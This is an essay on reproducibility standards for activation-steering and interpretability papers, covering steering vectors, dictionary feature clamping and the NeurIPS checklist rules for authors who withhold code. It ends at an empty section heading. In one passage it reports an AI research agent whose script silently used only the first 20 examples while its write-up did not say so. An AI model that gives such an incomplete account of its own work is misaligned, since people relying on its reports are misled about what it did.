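# Reproducibility standards for interpretability papers: what must be reported when code and artefacts are withheld

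## What does it mean to reproduce a steering study?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Many of their papers on language models report an intervention, in which the researchers altered those numbers while the model ran and its behaviour changed. How far anyone else can check such a result depends on what the researchers published besides the paper, and several well-known experiments come from companies that keep their models and code private. Reproducibility standards are the rules and customs about what researchers must report so that others can still check the result.

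### Steering, with and without a dictionary

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far, the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The individual numbers have no meaning of their own, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Concepts correspond to directions in the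 space, and a direction that researchers find in one model is of no use in a separately trained one, where the same concept will lie along a different direction.

Since the layers only ever add to the stream, an experimenter can add to it too, and that is steering. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used about the simplest version there is. They took Llama2-7B chat, a model anyone can download, and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. For honesty, a question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the answer that matches the behaviour and "No" as the one that doesn't. They appended the matching answer to each question, ran the model, and recorded the residual stream at layer 13 on the answer token. Then they did the same with the other answer. The average difference is the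 steering vector:

*v* = average over questions *x* of [ *a*(*x*, matching answer) − *a*(*x*, other answer) ]

where *a* stands for the recorded activations. To steer, they let the model answer new questions and replaced the residual stream *h* at layer 13 with *h* + *λv*. The multiplier *λ* is the steering strength, and in most of their runs it was 1.

Steering shifted the model's preference towards the matching answer on average, but it shifted the preference the other way on about a third of the questions, and on half of them for some behaviours. A steering result of this kind is a statistic over many prompts, so reproducing it means recovering an average or a rate, and a few striking transcripts cannot confirm or refute it.

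Researchers choose a behaviour before they build a steering vector, but with a feature dictionary they first train a second, much simpler network on the model's activations and then work out what each of its directions represents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic, using sparse autoencoders as the dictionaries. The encoder turns a residual-stream vector into a far longer list of feature activations, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero. The decoder rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of feature directions. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The rebuilt vectors captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

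Steering with a dictionary takes a few more steps. At every token, Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the part the dictionary rebuilds and the leftover error, fixed one feature in the rebuilt part at a chosen value ("clamping"), added the error back unchanged, and ran the remaining layers. If *d* is the feature's direction, *f* its natural activation and *c* the clamped value, the stream changes by (*c* − *f*)*d*. Clamping is therefore the same as adding a fixed vector, as in the simple method, where the feature would have been inactive, but the change is smaller where the feature was already active. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped at ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. "Maximum" here means the largest activation over the data used to train the dictionary, so an outsider can't reproduce that setting without the dictionary,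 or at least the feature's maximum and direction.

The same team also compared the two methods on seven concepts. Ordinary difference-of-averages vectors steered about as well as features on two and gave nothing useful on five. I would not read much into this kind of result, and neither

 do the authors, who built each vector from only a few example texts, tuned its strength by hand, and drew the seven concepts from cases where feature steering had already worked. For reproduction a more practical difference counts. A second team can rebuild a steering vector cheaply, since it is an average over some prompts. A dictionary takes a training run of its own, and nothing guarantees that a new run will turn up the same feature.

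### Rerun, reimplementation, replication on another model

Another team can check a steering study in three ways. It can rerun the original code on the original artefacts and see whether it gets the same numbers. It can reimplement the study by writing new code from the paper's description and testing the same claim on the same model. Or it can replicate the study by testing the claim on a different model, usually because the original model is private.

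These plain names avoid "reproducibility" and "replicability", which different groups define differently. In the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), "reproducibility" means consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" means consistent results on the same question from newly obtained data. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), an independent group reproduces a result with the authors' artefacts and replicates it with artefacts it develops entirely on its own. Until that year, the ACM used the two words the other way round. Running new code on the old prompts therefore counts as replication for the ACM and fits neither of the Academies' definitions, while Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*,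 classify it as "robust". Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, wrote that different groups use the terms "in utter contradiction with each other", and usage has not become much more consistent since. Calling a result "reproducible" therefore tells the reader very little unless the paper also states what materials the checkers had.

A successful rerun shows that the published code produces the published numbers. In many cases one can expect agreement almost to the last bit, according to the National Academies. It does not show that the code does what the paper describes. If a script adds the vector at the wrong layer, it will do so again on every machine. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes more generally that repeating the same code on the same data makes the same result likelier, errors included. Reruns often fail for mundane reasons.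 Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite an attempt to execute the code behind 601 papers on computer systems, which tested only whether the code would run, not whether its results were right. The code ran for 32.3 per cent of the papers when time was short and the authors were out of reach, and for 54.0 per cent with ample time and the authors available.

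Reimplementation is harder but provides stronger evidence when it succeeds. Two teams that write their programs separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so agreement is evidence that the effect is real and that the written description was good enough. Pineau and colleagues see significant value in reimplementation for this reason, though they add that having the original code makes it much easier. A failure is hard to interpret because the description may have left out a setting, either team may have a bug, or the effect may never have existed.

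A claim that also holds on another model is broader than the original paper could show, but the original numbers remain unchecked. A failure on another model can nearly always be explained without assuming the original result was wrong, because models differ in size, training data and much else, and nobody has good rules for when a finding should carry over. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the same point and asks what it would mean for two models to have "the same" mechanism. The mechanism could do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in a similar way, or occupy a similar region of the model's weights. Trott tested timing and depth on attention heads that look back at the preceding token, in small models that differed only in size and random starting point.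 The heads appeared at very similar points in training, but their depth varied considerably more. If depth varies this much between near-identical models, a replicator who copies a layer number from one company's model to another's and finds no effect has not refuted the original claim.

How closely results should agree also depends on the kind of reproduction. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) distinguishes between getting the same outcome, analysis and interpretation. For steering, the outcome is the text the model wrote, the analysis is the rate computed from it, and the interpretation is the claim about what the vector does. A rerun with fixed random seeds can aim for identical text. A reimplementation can reasonably aim for a similar rate, and a replication on another model only for the same conclusion.

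### The parts of a study, and which of them can stay private

Gundersen also sorts experiments by whether the authors share text alone, text and code, text and data, or all three. These categories are too coarse for steering studies. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines an artefact as any digital object that the authors created for a study or that the experiment generated, and a steering study has at least six kinds of artefact.

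| Part | What it is | What outsiders cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained network | Steer the same model |
| Code | Scripts that collect activations, alter them and score the answers | Rerun the study, or look up what the text leaves open |
| Steering vector or feature dictionary | The directions that the researchers add or clamp | Tell a badly built vector from a badly applied one |
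| Prompts | Texts for building the vector and for testing it | Start from the same material and ask the same questions |
| Judge model | The language model that grades the answers, with its instructions | Score new answers on the same scale |
| Raw outputs | The model's answers with and without steering | Read the answers, or grade them again |

Authors can hold back any one of these and release the rest, so "code not released" covers very different situations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) promises all code and data after acceptance. It gives the construction of its vector as explicit equations that depend only on a layer index and two other settings, so a patient reader could already program that part. Templeton and colleagues print the training objective of their dictionaries, the sizes and the clamping procedure, so others can try the method on other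 models. But Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on it. They also leave out the model's size and the units on some plots, and use a simplified tokenizer.

Sometimes the missing part belongs to a third party. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) steered seven models that anyone can download, named the layer for each, and built its vectors by comparing a prompt about a concept with 152 neutral words. It graded the answers by combining keyword matching with GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI offers as a service without publishing its weights. If OpenAI withdraws the model, nobody can rerun that part of the grading, even if everything else is released. The loss would matter little here because the two graders agreed more than 99 per cent of the time, but it could be serious in a study that relied on such a judge alone.

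### One imaginary study, three levels of access

Suppose a team reports that it can make a chat model more flattering. It writes 200 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt asking for flattery and one asking for candour. At layer 16 of 32, it subtracts the average activation for the candour prompts from the average for the flattery prompts. It then adds the resulting vector at strength 4 and asks the model 300 new questions. A judge model marks 12 per cent of the answers as flattering without steering and 61 per cent with it.

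If everything is public, a second team can rerun the code and quickly get 61 per cent too, or close to it if the model samples its words at random. The team can learn more by reading the 300 answers, trying a different judge, or checking the scripts. It might find, for example, that the scripts add the vector to the tokens of the question as well as those of the answer, a detail that the paper omits and a rerun alone would not reveal.

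Now suppose the original team withholds the code and the vector but uses a public model. The second team writes its own scripts. The paper doesn't specify which tokens its "average activations" come from, so the second team averages over whole prompts and gets 35 per cent. That missing detail alone can easily produce a gap of this size, so the mismatch doesn't show that the original was wrong. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the intervention fixed on three open models and changed only which texts and token positions supplied the activations, and average success ranged from about 0.20 to 0.48. The second team can at least try the alternatives one by one, since it has the model.

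The team could learn more if the original paper came with its vector, which is only a list of numbers. The team could then inject that vector with its own code. If this reproduces the 61 per cent, the problem was in how the team built its own vector; if not, it should check the injection or the grading. Measuring the angle between the two vectors would be of limited help. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same samples with differently worded prompts, and the vectors steered about equally well even though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

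If the model is private too, the second team has to pick another one, perhaps with 48 layers and a wider residual stream. Layer 16 could then mean the sixteenth layer or the halfway point, and strength 4 doesn't carry over because the new vector has a different length. So the team searches over layers and strengths, and flattery rises from 20 to 44 per cent. This is decent support for the idea that the recipe makes chat models more flattering, but it doesn't show whether 61 per cent was right for the original model. If the search had found nothing, the first team could have answered that their model is larger or was trained differently, and no outsider could have shown otherwise.

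Even then, the authors could publish the 300 questions with both sets of answers. Anyone could grade those answers again without access to the model, and check whether the 61 per cent figure depends on the choice of judge. If the answers are withheld too, readers have to trust the reported figure.

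## What does NeurIPS require of authors who do not release their code?

NeurIPS lets authors keep their code private, but it expects every paper to give other researchers a workable way to reproduce the results. Authors address both points in a checklist published with the paper. These rules apply only to papers submitted to the conference, so Anthropic did not have to complete the checklist for its Claude 3 Sonnet study, which it published on its own website. The checklist is still a good source for a standard, because it treats code release and reproducibility as separate questions and other conferences have borrowed from it.

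### From a code policy to a checklist

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a code policy, a checklist, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Pineau and colleagues, in their report on that year's programme, describe a lenient policy. It covered only papers that ran experiments with a new algorithm. The organisers expected code for those papers but did not require it, and they wanted it only after acceptance. Authors could submit a new implementation instead of the code that had produced the results, and the code did not have to run if it depended on private data or unreleased libraries. A paper that steers a model by a known method to learn about the model contains no new algorithm, so the policy would not have covered it.

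Researchers objected even to this policy. Some said their data were confidential or their software proprietary. Others said that nobody could afford to rerun the largest experiments, or that running someone's code merely repeats their mistakes. In reply to the objection about proprietary software, Pineau and colleagues could point out that many industry authors did supply code, usually after acceptance, and that industry papers had a higher acceptance rate than university papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to 74.4 per cent in 2019, though sharing code was becoming more common anyway, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

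The checklist took roughly its present form in 2021, when the four programme chairs combined the reproducibility questions with others on limitations, ethics and social impact (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). They put it in the paper template so that authors would see it while still writing. Most questions concerned disclosure, such as whether authors had included their code. The chairs generally preferred a "Yes", but they expected some authors to answer "No" and did not consider that grounds for rejection. They wanted authors to think about each gap, ideally close it, and at least record it. This can only work if a "No" does little to hurt a paper's chances, since authors who fear rejection will find a way to answer "Yes".

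NeurIPS has since tightened its checklist requirements. In 2021, authors could leave their answers unexplained and drop the checklist from the final paper, and explanations were still optional in NeurIPS (2022). The template in NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to justify every answer in one or two sentences. NeurIPS now rejects papers without review if they lack the checklist, and it publishes the final answers with the paper, so anyone who fails to reproduce a result can look up what its authors told the reviewers.

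### Code is optional, a route to the result is not

The NeurIPS checklist covers reproducibility in item 4 and open data and code in item 5. NeurIPS treats a "No" on item 4 very differently from a "No" on item 5.

Under item 4, authors state whether the paper discloses all the information needed to reproduce its main experimental results, so far as those results affect its main claims. This applies "regardless of whether the code and data are provided or not". Under item 5, they state whether the data and code are openly available, with instructions good enough to reproduce the main results faithfully. For a full "Yes" to item 5, NeurIPS asks for the exact command and software environment, and scripts for the baselines as well as the new method. If the scripts cover only some of the experiments, the authors should list the missing ones and say why they were left out.

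A "No" on item 5 is acceptable. Reviewers may not reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new open-source benchmark. On item 4, the NeurIPS template warns authors that a "No" "will not be perceived well by the reviewers", and NeurIPS requires every submission to provide "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". NeurIPS therefore lets a team keep its scripts private, even though others then can't rerun them, but it wants others to be able to reimplement the work.

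According to the template's general instructions, a "No" is not normally a ground for rejection, and a weak answer to item 4 counts against a paper without automatically leading to rejection. Authors still have an incentive to overstate their answer to item 4, because an honest "No" there hurts the paper and reviewers mostly have to take the authors' word. An honest "No" on item 5 does little harm, and reviewers could often find out for themselves whether code exists.

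A company that withholds the code for a steering study has to answer "No" to item 5, rather than "N/A". The guidelines under that item reserve "N/A" for papers whose experiments need no code, and a steering study always needs some. This applies even though the general instructions define "N/A" as either "not applicable" or "not available", which could be read to cover proprietary code.

The checklist guide on the NeurIPS website is less strict than the template. It gives "no because the code is proprietary" as an example of an acceptable answer to item 5, contains no warning about item 4, and still describes justifications as optional. An author who read only the guide could conclude that those who withhold code have nothing more to report. Authors submit the template, so its stricter wording is a safer indication of what reviewers will expect.

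### The handbook's rules on code

The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) encourages authors to upload code with the submission so that reviewers can judge the work better. Separate NeurIPS code guidelines "strongly" encourage code whenever a main contribution depends on an experimental result, which covers practically every steering study. The code should ideally run as it stands. If it does not, the authors must explain why, and NeurIPS suggests two possible reasons: the experiment needs specialised hardware, or the code relies on closed libraries that do not contain the algorithm the paper claims as its contribution.

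The second reason matters for companies. The scripts behind a steering experiment on a private model usually call the company's internal software, so they would not run elsewhere. They could still be very useful to readers, because they show which layer the team altered, which tokens it averaged over and how it scaled the vector. Nothing in the rules stops a company from submitting such scripts with a note that they will not run. Reviewers have to keep submitted code confidential, so the company could show it to them before deciding on a public release, though NeurIPS asks for public links once a paper is accepted.

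NeurIPS gives reviewers inconsistent guidance on how much weight to give reproducibility. The handbook reminds them that a "No" on the checklist is typically not a ground for rejection. On the review form, however, "inadequate reproducibility" is an example of a fault that merits 2 out of 6, a clear reject, and a paper needs good to excellent reproducibility for a 5. The code of ethics, which is included in the handbook, is stricter. It says every submission should include enough information to reproduce the results described, though a description of the software may be enough, and a breach of the ethics code can in principle lead to a paper losing its published status. Yet the general reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026) treat reproducibility as a special merit, calling a paper "superbly written" if an expert could use it to reproduce the results. A reviewer could therefore cite the rules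 to support either rejecting or accepting a vague steering paper.

### Items 6 to 8 in a steering study

The remaining reproducibility items cover details that another team would otherwise look up in the code. The imaginary flattery study, in which 61 per cent of 300 answers were marked as flattering, is a convenient test case for these items.

Item 6 covers the experimental settings. Authors state whether they have specified the training and test details that readers need to understand the results, such as the data splits, the type of optimiser, the hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose by hand) and how they chose them. NeurIPS evidently had model training in mind. A team that builds a steering vector from averages uses no optimiser, and it has to work out for itself that its hyperparameters include the layer, the strength and the token positions.

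The words "how they were chosen" are the most valuable part of the item. Suppose the flattery team tried all 32 layers at five strengths each, or 160 settings, and reported the best. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that every setting really produced flattery 55 per cent of the time. If the measured rates varied independently, the best of the 160 would reach about 63 per cent on 300 questions by luck alone. A reader who knows about the search can allow for this, or ask whether the team confirmed the winning setting on fresh questions. The 2019 checklist was more explicit, requiring authors to say whether they had given the range of hyperparameters considered, the method of selecting the best, and the exact number of evaluation runs. The broader 2026 question makes it easier to answer "Yes" without mentioning the size of the search.

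NeurIPS asks authors to put enough detail in the main text for readers to make sense of the results, and allows the rest to go into the code, an appendix or other supplementary material. A team that withholds its code has to put nearly all of the rest in the appendix. But NeurIPS tells authors to think of the appendix as "optional reading", and tells reviewers that they need not read supplementary material. Authors can therefore truthfully answer "Yes" even if the details are in an appendix that no reviewer has read.

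Item 7 concerns error bars or other information on statistical significance. Authors should say which source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. For the flattery study, the simplest calculation treats the 300 questions as a random sample:

standard error = √(0.61 × 0.39 / 300) ≈ 0.028

That gives a 95 per cent interval from about 55.5 to 66.5 per cent. The interval covers only the variation due to which questions the team asked, but a new set of 200 prompt pairs would also yield a somewhat different vector, and another judge would mark some answers differently. The second team in the earlier example got 35 per cent, far outside the interval, because it had averaged over different tokens. Unless the authors name the source of variation, as item 7 requires, a reader could easily mistake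 the interval for the range in which a reimplementation's result should fall.

Symmetric error bars fail for rare behaviours, and NeurIPS warns about this case in the template. If 3 answers out of 300 are flattering, the formula above gives 1 per cent plus or minus 1.1, so the lower end is below zero. An exact binomial interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. Many authors do not choose an interval at all. In 2019, according to Pineau and colleagues, authors declared error bars not applicable in 36 per cent of submissions, although only 9 per cent were primarily theoretical.

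Under item 8, authors report the computing resources behind each experiment: the type of processor, the memory, the running time, and the total compute. They should also disclose whether the whole project, including preliminary and failed runs, used more compute than the reported experiments. For a steering study, this is an indirect check on how many settings the team tried, since trying 160 takes far more computing time than a single run, but it doesn't reveal which settings failed. Running times on known hardware can also help outsiders estimate a model's size, so a company that keeps the size secret, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet, might well answer "No" here.

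### What the rule means for a closed model

If the model is private, the second team cannot download it, and compliance depends on what counts as a reasonable avenue for reproducibility. In the guidelines to item 4, NeurIPS acknowledges that reproducibility "may be tricky in some cases" and lets authors describe how they provide for it. Access to a closed-source model may be limited, for example to registered users, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

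The kind of access that NeurIPS gives as an example works reasonably well for a paper about what a model writes. If the paper claims that a commercial chatbot solves 80 per cent of some set of puzzles, anyone with an account can give it the puzzles. But an ordinary chat service only accepts and returns text, so users cannot read the residual stream or add a vector to it. They therefore cannot check a steering claim unless the company also offers a way to intervene on the activations.

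What authors should report also depends on how they describe their contribution. For a new algorithm, the guidelines say the paper should make clear how to reproduce it. For a new architecture, the paper should describe it fully. For a new model, the authors should either give access to it or explain how to build an equivalent. A discovery about the internals of an existing private model fits none of these cases. If its authors present the work as a new steering method, clear instructions for reproducing the method are enough. If they present it as a finding about the model, they have to rely on the vaguer clause about closed models.

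Other teams can apply the method in the Claude 3 Sonnet study to their own models, so a "Yes" on item 4 would be reasonable for it as a methods paper, despite some missing details. But the study also reports findings about Claude 3 Sonnet itself, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and outsiders cannot reproduce those from the published method.

Read strictly, item 4 requires a paper whose main claim concerns the internals of a private model to offer more than a description. NeurIPS does not define the word "verifying", so a more lenient reviewer could accept something weaker, such as published answers that others can grade again. The strict reading seems closer to the item's purpose, which is to let someone outside the company find out whether the result holds. For confidential datasets, Pineau and colleagues suggested adding results on an open dataset beside the private ones. The equivalent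 here would be to repeat the experiment on an open model, which at least gives other teams something they can reproduce exactly.

A company may also withhold a model or a vector because others could misuse it. Under item 11 and the code of ethics, authors should put safeguards on risky releases, but neither exempts them from item 4.

### What a reviewer could check in three steering papers

Three steering papers from 2026 show how much a reviewer can verify under different release arrangements. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* promises to release everything after acceptance, which amounts to a "No" on item 5 with a justification. A reviewer can check that the printed equations determine the vector, but not that the authors will keep their promise. The release is due only after the reviewers have made their decision, and in the main track NeurIPS encourages but does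 not require code release for accepted papers.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) describes its experiments in detail in the main text. It argues that steering often misfires because a small part of the usual steering vector lies along "sharp" directions, in which a tiny push changes the model's behaviour a lot and unpredictably. The experiments covered 36 conditions, from three open models, four behaviours and three layers per model. For each behaviour, 20 pairs of prompts were used to build the vector, 12 prompts to find the sharp directions and 100 to test the effect at ten strengths from 0.25 to 5, with no overlap between the sets. Finding the directions took about 40 seconds per layer on a single graphics processor. A "Yes" on items 6 and 8 could cite these passages, and a reviewer could confirm within minutes that the numbers are there.

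It takes longer to judge whether the reported details are sufficient. In their method section, Azizi and colleagues write the activation as one vector per prompt, without an index for the token it comes from. Token position can greatly affect steering, so a careful reviewer would look for it in the appendices. A reviewer can check the statistics only because the authors state that they used 100 test prompts. Steering along the sharp directions alone pushed behaviour the wrong way in 53 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the condition, and the paper counts all 36 conditions as reversals. With 100 prompts, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the condition at 53 per cent is indistinguishable from chance. Most of the other conditions are well above that, so the general finding holds.

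The third paper links to public code on its first page, the plainest possible "Yes" on item 5. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, replace the fixed steering vector with a direction that depends on the current activation, drawing it towards examples of the wanted behaviour and away from examples of the unwanted one. Their main equation contains a step size *η*. In the simplest version of the method, the equation reduces to ordinary steering:

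*x* → *x* + *ηv*

In a remark, Abdullaev and colleagues add that all their experiments used a normalised update, which in the same simple version is:

*x* → *x* + *ηv*/‖*v*‖

where ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. If the vector has length 10 and *η* is 4, the first formula moves the activation by 40 and the second by 4. A reader who programmed the main equation and missed the remark would steer ten times too hard and might well conclude that the method produces gibberish. The authors did include the remark. Had they forgotten it, the paper would have looked just as complete, its authors could have answered "Yes" to item 4 in good faith, and only the code would have given the discrepancy away.

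Public code helps only if somebody reads it. In the survey after the 2019 reviews, according to Pineau and colleagues, reviewers reported in 5,298 cases that a paper had come with code. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, they had no code and wished they had. Reviewers often wanted code, but in more than half of the cases where they had it, they did not look at it, and those who looked did not necessarily run it.

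### Do checklists improve papers?

There is little direct evidence on whether the checklist helps. Pineau and colleagues found that 34 per cent of reviewers in 2019 considered the checklist answers useful for evaluating a submission. Papers with more "Yes" answers tended to do better, but they warn that a paper's topic or reviewers' expectations could explain this. They report no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of papers.

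They could also compare one answer with what reviewers saw. In about 40 per cent of submissions, authors reported that they had provided code, and at least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5 per cent of those. Some reviewers may have overlooked a link, so the remaining 28.5 per cent isn't a rate of false answers, but it does suggest that a "Yes" on code needs checking. The presence of code is also about the easiest thing on the form to check. It is far harder to check whether a paper discloses everything that a second team would need, and there is no comparable figure for that.

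The largest body of data comes from research on natural language processing (NLP), where conferences introduced a similar checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences. Authors said they provided code for 46 per cent of submissions. At the two conferences where reviewers rated reproducibility on a scale from 1 to 5, submissions with code scored 0.30 points higher, the largest difference for any checklist item. The acceptance rate was nearly the same with and without code. Reviewers apparently noticed when code was missing but did not hold it against the paper, which is what NeurIPS asks of its own reviewers under item 5.

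The ratings record how reproducible a paper looked to its reviewers, who did not have to try reproducing it. Part of the gap may also have little to do with code, because authors who withheld it often left out other things. Only 29.8 per cent of the submissions without code reported all the items on computing costs, and 21.2 per cent reported none of them. In 19.6 per cent, the authors admitted, on a form that reviewers could read, that they had not explained their evaluation metrics. This is the most worrying finding if descriptions are to take the place of code, because the papers that most needed a full description often lacked one.

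Reviewers were also forgiving about data. Nearly one in eleven submissions with newly collected data neither shared the data nor described how they were collected. The conferences accepted 28.9 per cent of these, compared with 39.4 per cent of all submissions in the analysis. A steering paper that withholds its prompts and does not explain how its authors wrote them would be much like these submissions.

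Magnusson and colleagues also compared authors' checklist answers with a hand check of 50 papers from 2018, and found that reporting had increased on eight of ten items after the checklist was introduced. The comparison favours the checklist, because the later figures come from authors' own answers and the 2018 figures from someone else's inspection. The rates hardly changed over the following year, so reporting seems to have improved once and then stalled. Reviewers viewed the checklist more favourably than NeurIPS reviewers had in 2019, with 17 per cent finding it very useful and 60 per cent somewhat useful.

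A more basic objection is that authors can record their intentions on a checklist, and nobody checks whether they carry them out. From comments in the NLP data, Magnusson and colleagues found that some authors had answered "Yes" for code they had not yet released but planned to release on acceptance, while others in the same position had answered "No" or "N/A". Some people also seem to have filled in the form without reading it. Submissions with "Yes" for every item had a lower acceptance rate than the trend would predict, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these answers did not describe the paper.

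A checklist answer is best treated as a pointer to a passage that someone can check. NeurIPS already asks authors who answer "Yes" to name the section that supports it, and it publishes the answers. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing them so that they could be checked, because the conferences they studied had kept the responses private. A false "Yes" stays attached to the paper permanently. It may embarrass the authors when a second team looks for the missing layer number, but by then the paper has long been through review.

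### Other conferences, and the track where code can be compulsory

The NLP checklist was more concrete than the NeurIPS form. Authors stated whether they had reported the number of parameters in each model, the bounds for each hyperparameter and, at three of the four conferences, the number of search trials. A steering team that had tried 160 settings without reporting it could not honestly have answered "Yes" on search trials, and a company that kept its model size secret would have had to answer "No" on parameters. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) have since adopted a broader form. Their shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, describes it as largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and two earlier NLP checklists. AAAI, a general AI conference, has required its own checklist since 2021. Several other conferences, including the computer-vision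 conference CVPR, offered authors a checklist without collecting the answers, according to Magnusson and colleagues.

NeurIPS has stricter rules for its Evaluations and Datasets track, which takes papers on how to test AI systems, including new benchmarks, audits and reproductions of earlier evaluations. In the call for papers, NeurIPS (2026) makes code compulsory at submission if the main contribution is something that others are meant to run, such as a benchmark suite or a software tool. The code must be documented and executable, and NeurIPS may reject a paper without review if reviewers cannot access it. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) explains that the code also had to be in final form by the paper deadline of 6 May, so a promise to release it on acceptance was not enough. A standard test for steering vectors would fall under this rule.

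Analytical and empirical papers in the track may omit code if they contain enough detail for a meaningful review, but authors must explain the omission in a separate field. NeurIPS (2026) instructs reviewers to evaluate that explanation and decide whether they can assess the claims without the code. If they cannot, they may recommend rejection. This is stricter than the main track, where authors who withhold code need only give a sentence or two of explanation on the checklist. A team that reimplements someone else's evaluation of steering can submit to this track, but if it keeps its own code private, reviewers must make sure that others can verify its claims independently.

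## Is a written description an adequate substitute for code?

A careful written description is often enough for another team to test whether a claim holds. It is much less useful for getting the same numbers or finding out why the numbers differ. NeurIPS lets authors keep their code private as long as the paper gives some way to reproduce the result, and for most such papers the only way is to work from the text. Several groups have measured how often a study can be rebuilt from text alone, at first by rebuilding studies by hand and more recently by using AI agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own.

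### What code records and what text adds

Code contains every choice behind a result, including choices the authors never noticed. A script that collects activations may call a library function that pads short prompts with empty tokens to make all prompts in a batch the same length. If the padding goes at the end, "the last token" can be an empty one. An author who never thought about padding can't describe it in the paper, but anyone with the script can look it up. Even when authors know about a choice, they often describe it vaguely. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers for *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* and found the description of the implementation ambiguous in 12 of them. They add that a precise description usually needs more space than a paper allows.

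A written description has some advantages over code. In a script, a file path and a layer number look equally important, whereas a writer has to decide which of them a reader needs. A team that works from the text is also unlikely to repeat the authors' coding mistakes.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows the value of both a written description and code. An AI agent had studied how a language model predicts acronyms. It reported a correlation score of 0.66 for the circuit it found, meaning the parts of the model that seemed to produce the predictions. A second agent followed the written instructions and got 0.72. The original script had used only the first 20 examples, which the write-up did not mention. Rerunning the script would have returned 0.66 every time, so it took a fresh calculation to expose the shortcut, but without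 the script nobody could have said why the numbers differed.

### The case against relying on code

Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, argue that conferences put too much faith in attached code. In their view, work that others can rerun but cannot reimplement is at best "ineffective science", because nobody really understands why it works. They also describe a moral hazard in which authors who attach code can leave awkward details out of the paper, and reviewers who run the code may see that it works without checking that it does what the paper describes. Reviewers could read the code to check, but Raff and Farris cite decades of research suggesting that code is harder to understand than well-written prose.

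Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, an influential 2013 method for turning words into vectors. Many researchers studied why it worked so well, but they used the released program or direct translations of it. For six years, nobody publicly documented that the program's steps differ from those in the paper. As far as Raff and Farris know, nobody has reproduced word2vec from the paper. They think the field would have been better off without the code, because failed attempts to reproduce the method would have pushed the authors to correct their description.

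I doubt that this would have happened. Somebody could establish the mismatch only because there was a program to compare with the paper. Without it, people would have known that their own versions worked less well, and many would have blamed themselves. The 2014 follow-up paper on word2vec is something of a test case, and there the missing code did not lead to a usable description. Raff and Farris mention that people have also failed to reproduce this paper, including one of its own authors. Gundersen and colleagues included it in their sample, found no original code, and had no result after 40 hours of work.

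The other example is Adam, which many researchers use by default to adjust a network's weights during training. Adam is simple, and plenty of people have programmed it from the paper. But neither the paper nor the code explains how the default settings were chosen. Later researchers got large improvements by correcting how Adam handles one of these settings, and in the meantime different subfields had adjusted the defaults in their own ways. Similarly, a steering script may show that the strength was 4 without showing what else the researchers tried. This is a good argument for explaining settings in the text, but I don't see how withholding the code would have helped.

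Raff and Farris also cite studies from the 1990s in which independent programs for the same calculation, given identical inputs, agreed to only one significant figure. They warn that having somebody's code does not make the result right. The studies are equally a reason for caution about reimplementation, since a second team could work from a complete description and still get a different number from the published one.

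They call their article an opinion piece, say they are not arguing that papers without code are usually better, and admit that they don't know how to design a good experiment on the question.

### Two attempts to reproduce papers by hand

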